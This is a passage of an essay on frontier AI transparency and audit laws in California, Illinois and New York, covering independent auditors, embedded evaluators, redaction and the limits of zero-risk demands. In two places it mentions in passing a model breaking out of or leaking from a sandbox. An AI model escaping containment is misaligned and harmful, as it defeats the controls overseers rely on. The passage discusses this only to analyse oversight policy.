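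Another objection is that the ban may lead companies to keep quiet. A reader's comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company can avoid the risk of a misleading statement by not talking about catastrophic risk at all, which could mean fewer warnings as well as fewer reassurances. The danger seems real for interviews and blog posts, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the role of outside evaluators.

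The rules are weaker for models that a company uses only internally, and the events of 2026 suggest that these models matter. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), large developers must send the state a summary of how they assess the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so an official may know that a company's public confidence is unjustified while its customers have no way to find out.

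### Auditors and outside evaluators

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also keep a full copy while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, lists failure to get the audit among the punishable offences.

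The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, the published procedures that the law requires it to have. This is narrower than checking whether its models are safe. If a developer promises in its framework only that staff will test each sandbox once a year, an auditor could confirm that they did, and the developer could advertise a clean audit, even if a sandbox had started to leak a week after its test. The audit is good evidence against one kind of deception, in which a company describes precautions that it does not take. California's complaint accuses OpenAI of something similar by alleging that the company failed to follow its internal policies.

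The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Even if the fee is fixed, an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient. The developer's customers would therefore be relying on a second declaration from someone whose interests only partly match theirs.

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory could answer harder questions, because they can see tests as they happen. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies joined an agreement, organised by the White House, that includes outside auditors, though NPR points out that it is nonbinding. A company that ended the arrangement would break its word and might lose some trust, but it would owe no penalty.

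How much an evaluator's approval is worth depends on what happens to bad news. Suppose an evaluator reports a serious flaw 80 per cent of the time when there is one, and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there isn't. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio in favour of "no serious flaw" of

0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75

Now suppose the developer can get half of the bad reports softened until they read like clean ones. Clean reports become slightly more common when there is no flaw and much more common when there is one, so the ratio falls to

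(0.95 + 0.025) / (0.20 + 0.40) ≈ 1.6

The public learns much less, even though the evaluator is as skilled as before. An outsider should therefore find out whether evaluators choose what to examine, whether they can publish without permission, and what they have access to. An evaluator who reads only the logs that a company provides shares the company's blind spots, so their agreement adds little evidence to the company's own claim.

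### What developers can reasonably withhold

Developers have good reasons not to publish all their evidence. A detailed account of how a model broke out of a sandbox could help someone make another model do the same. Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons may themselves contain dangerous information. If the exact test questions become public, later models may learn the answers in training, which would make the test useless. Details of a company's safety training can also show competitors how it builds its models.

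The California and Illinois laws accept these reasons and let developers redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. California requires a developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements help a reader tell a company that has evidence it cannot show from one that has none, but they don't help much if the company decides for itself what counts as a trade secret and nobody checks.

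When a developer says its safety tests must stay secret, the best response is often to give a regulator or evaluator full access, so that they can say whether the tests support the public claim without revealing how the tests worked. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI did not do this, and instead answered subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the office. If the state's account is right, fear of helping attackers can explain why OpenAI kept the details from the public, but it is a poor explanation for keeping them from state investigators.

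Developers can also fairly object when critics demand proof that a system carries no risk. Nobody can prove that, so the demand would keep every system off the market, including those that make people safer. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 155 more injury crashes than its cars over the distance the cars cover each quarter. A regulator who insisted on zero risk would have allowed those additional crashes by keeping the cars off the road.

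OpenAI has made a similar argument about AI in general. The Los Angeles Times quotes a statement by Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that compares AI safeguards with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. People accepted some danger from cars and made driving safer over time. The comparison works well for frequent, limited harms, because most people survive each accident and can learn from it, but less well for an incident too large for any insurer to cover. Before Waymo put its cars on the road, people knew roughly how often human drivers crashed, and a bad month would have injured a limited number of people. Nobody has a comparable rate for the worst risks from frontier models, and the first bad result could do far too much damage to be treated as a lesson.
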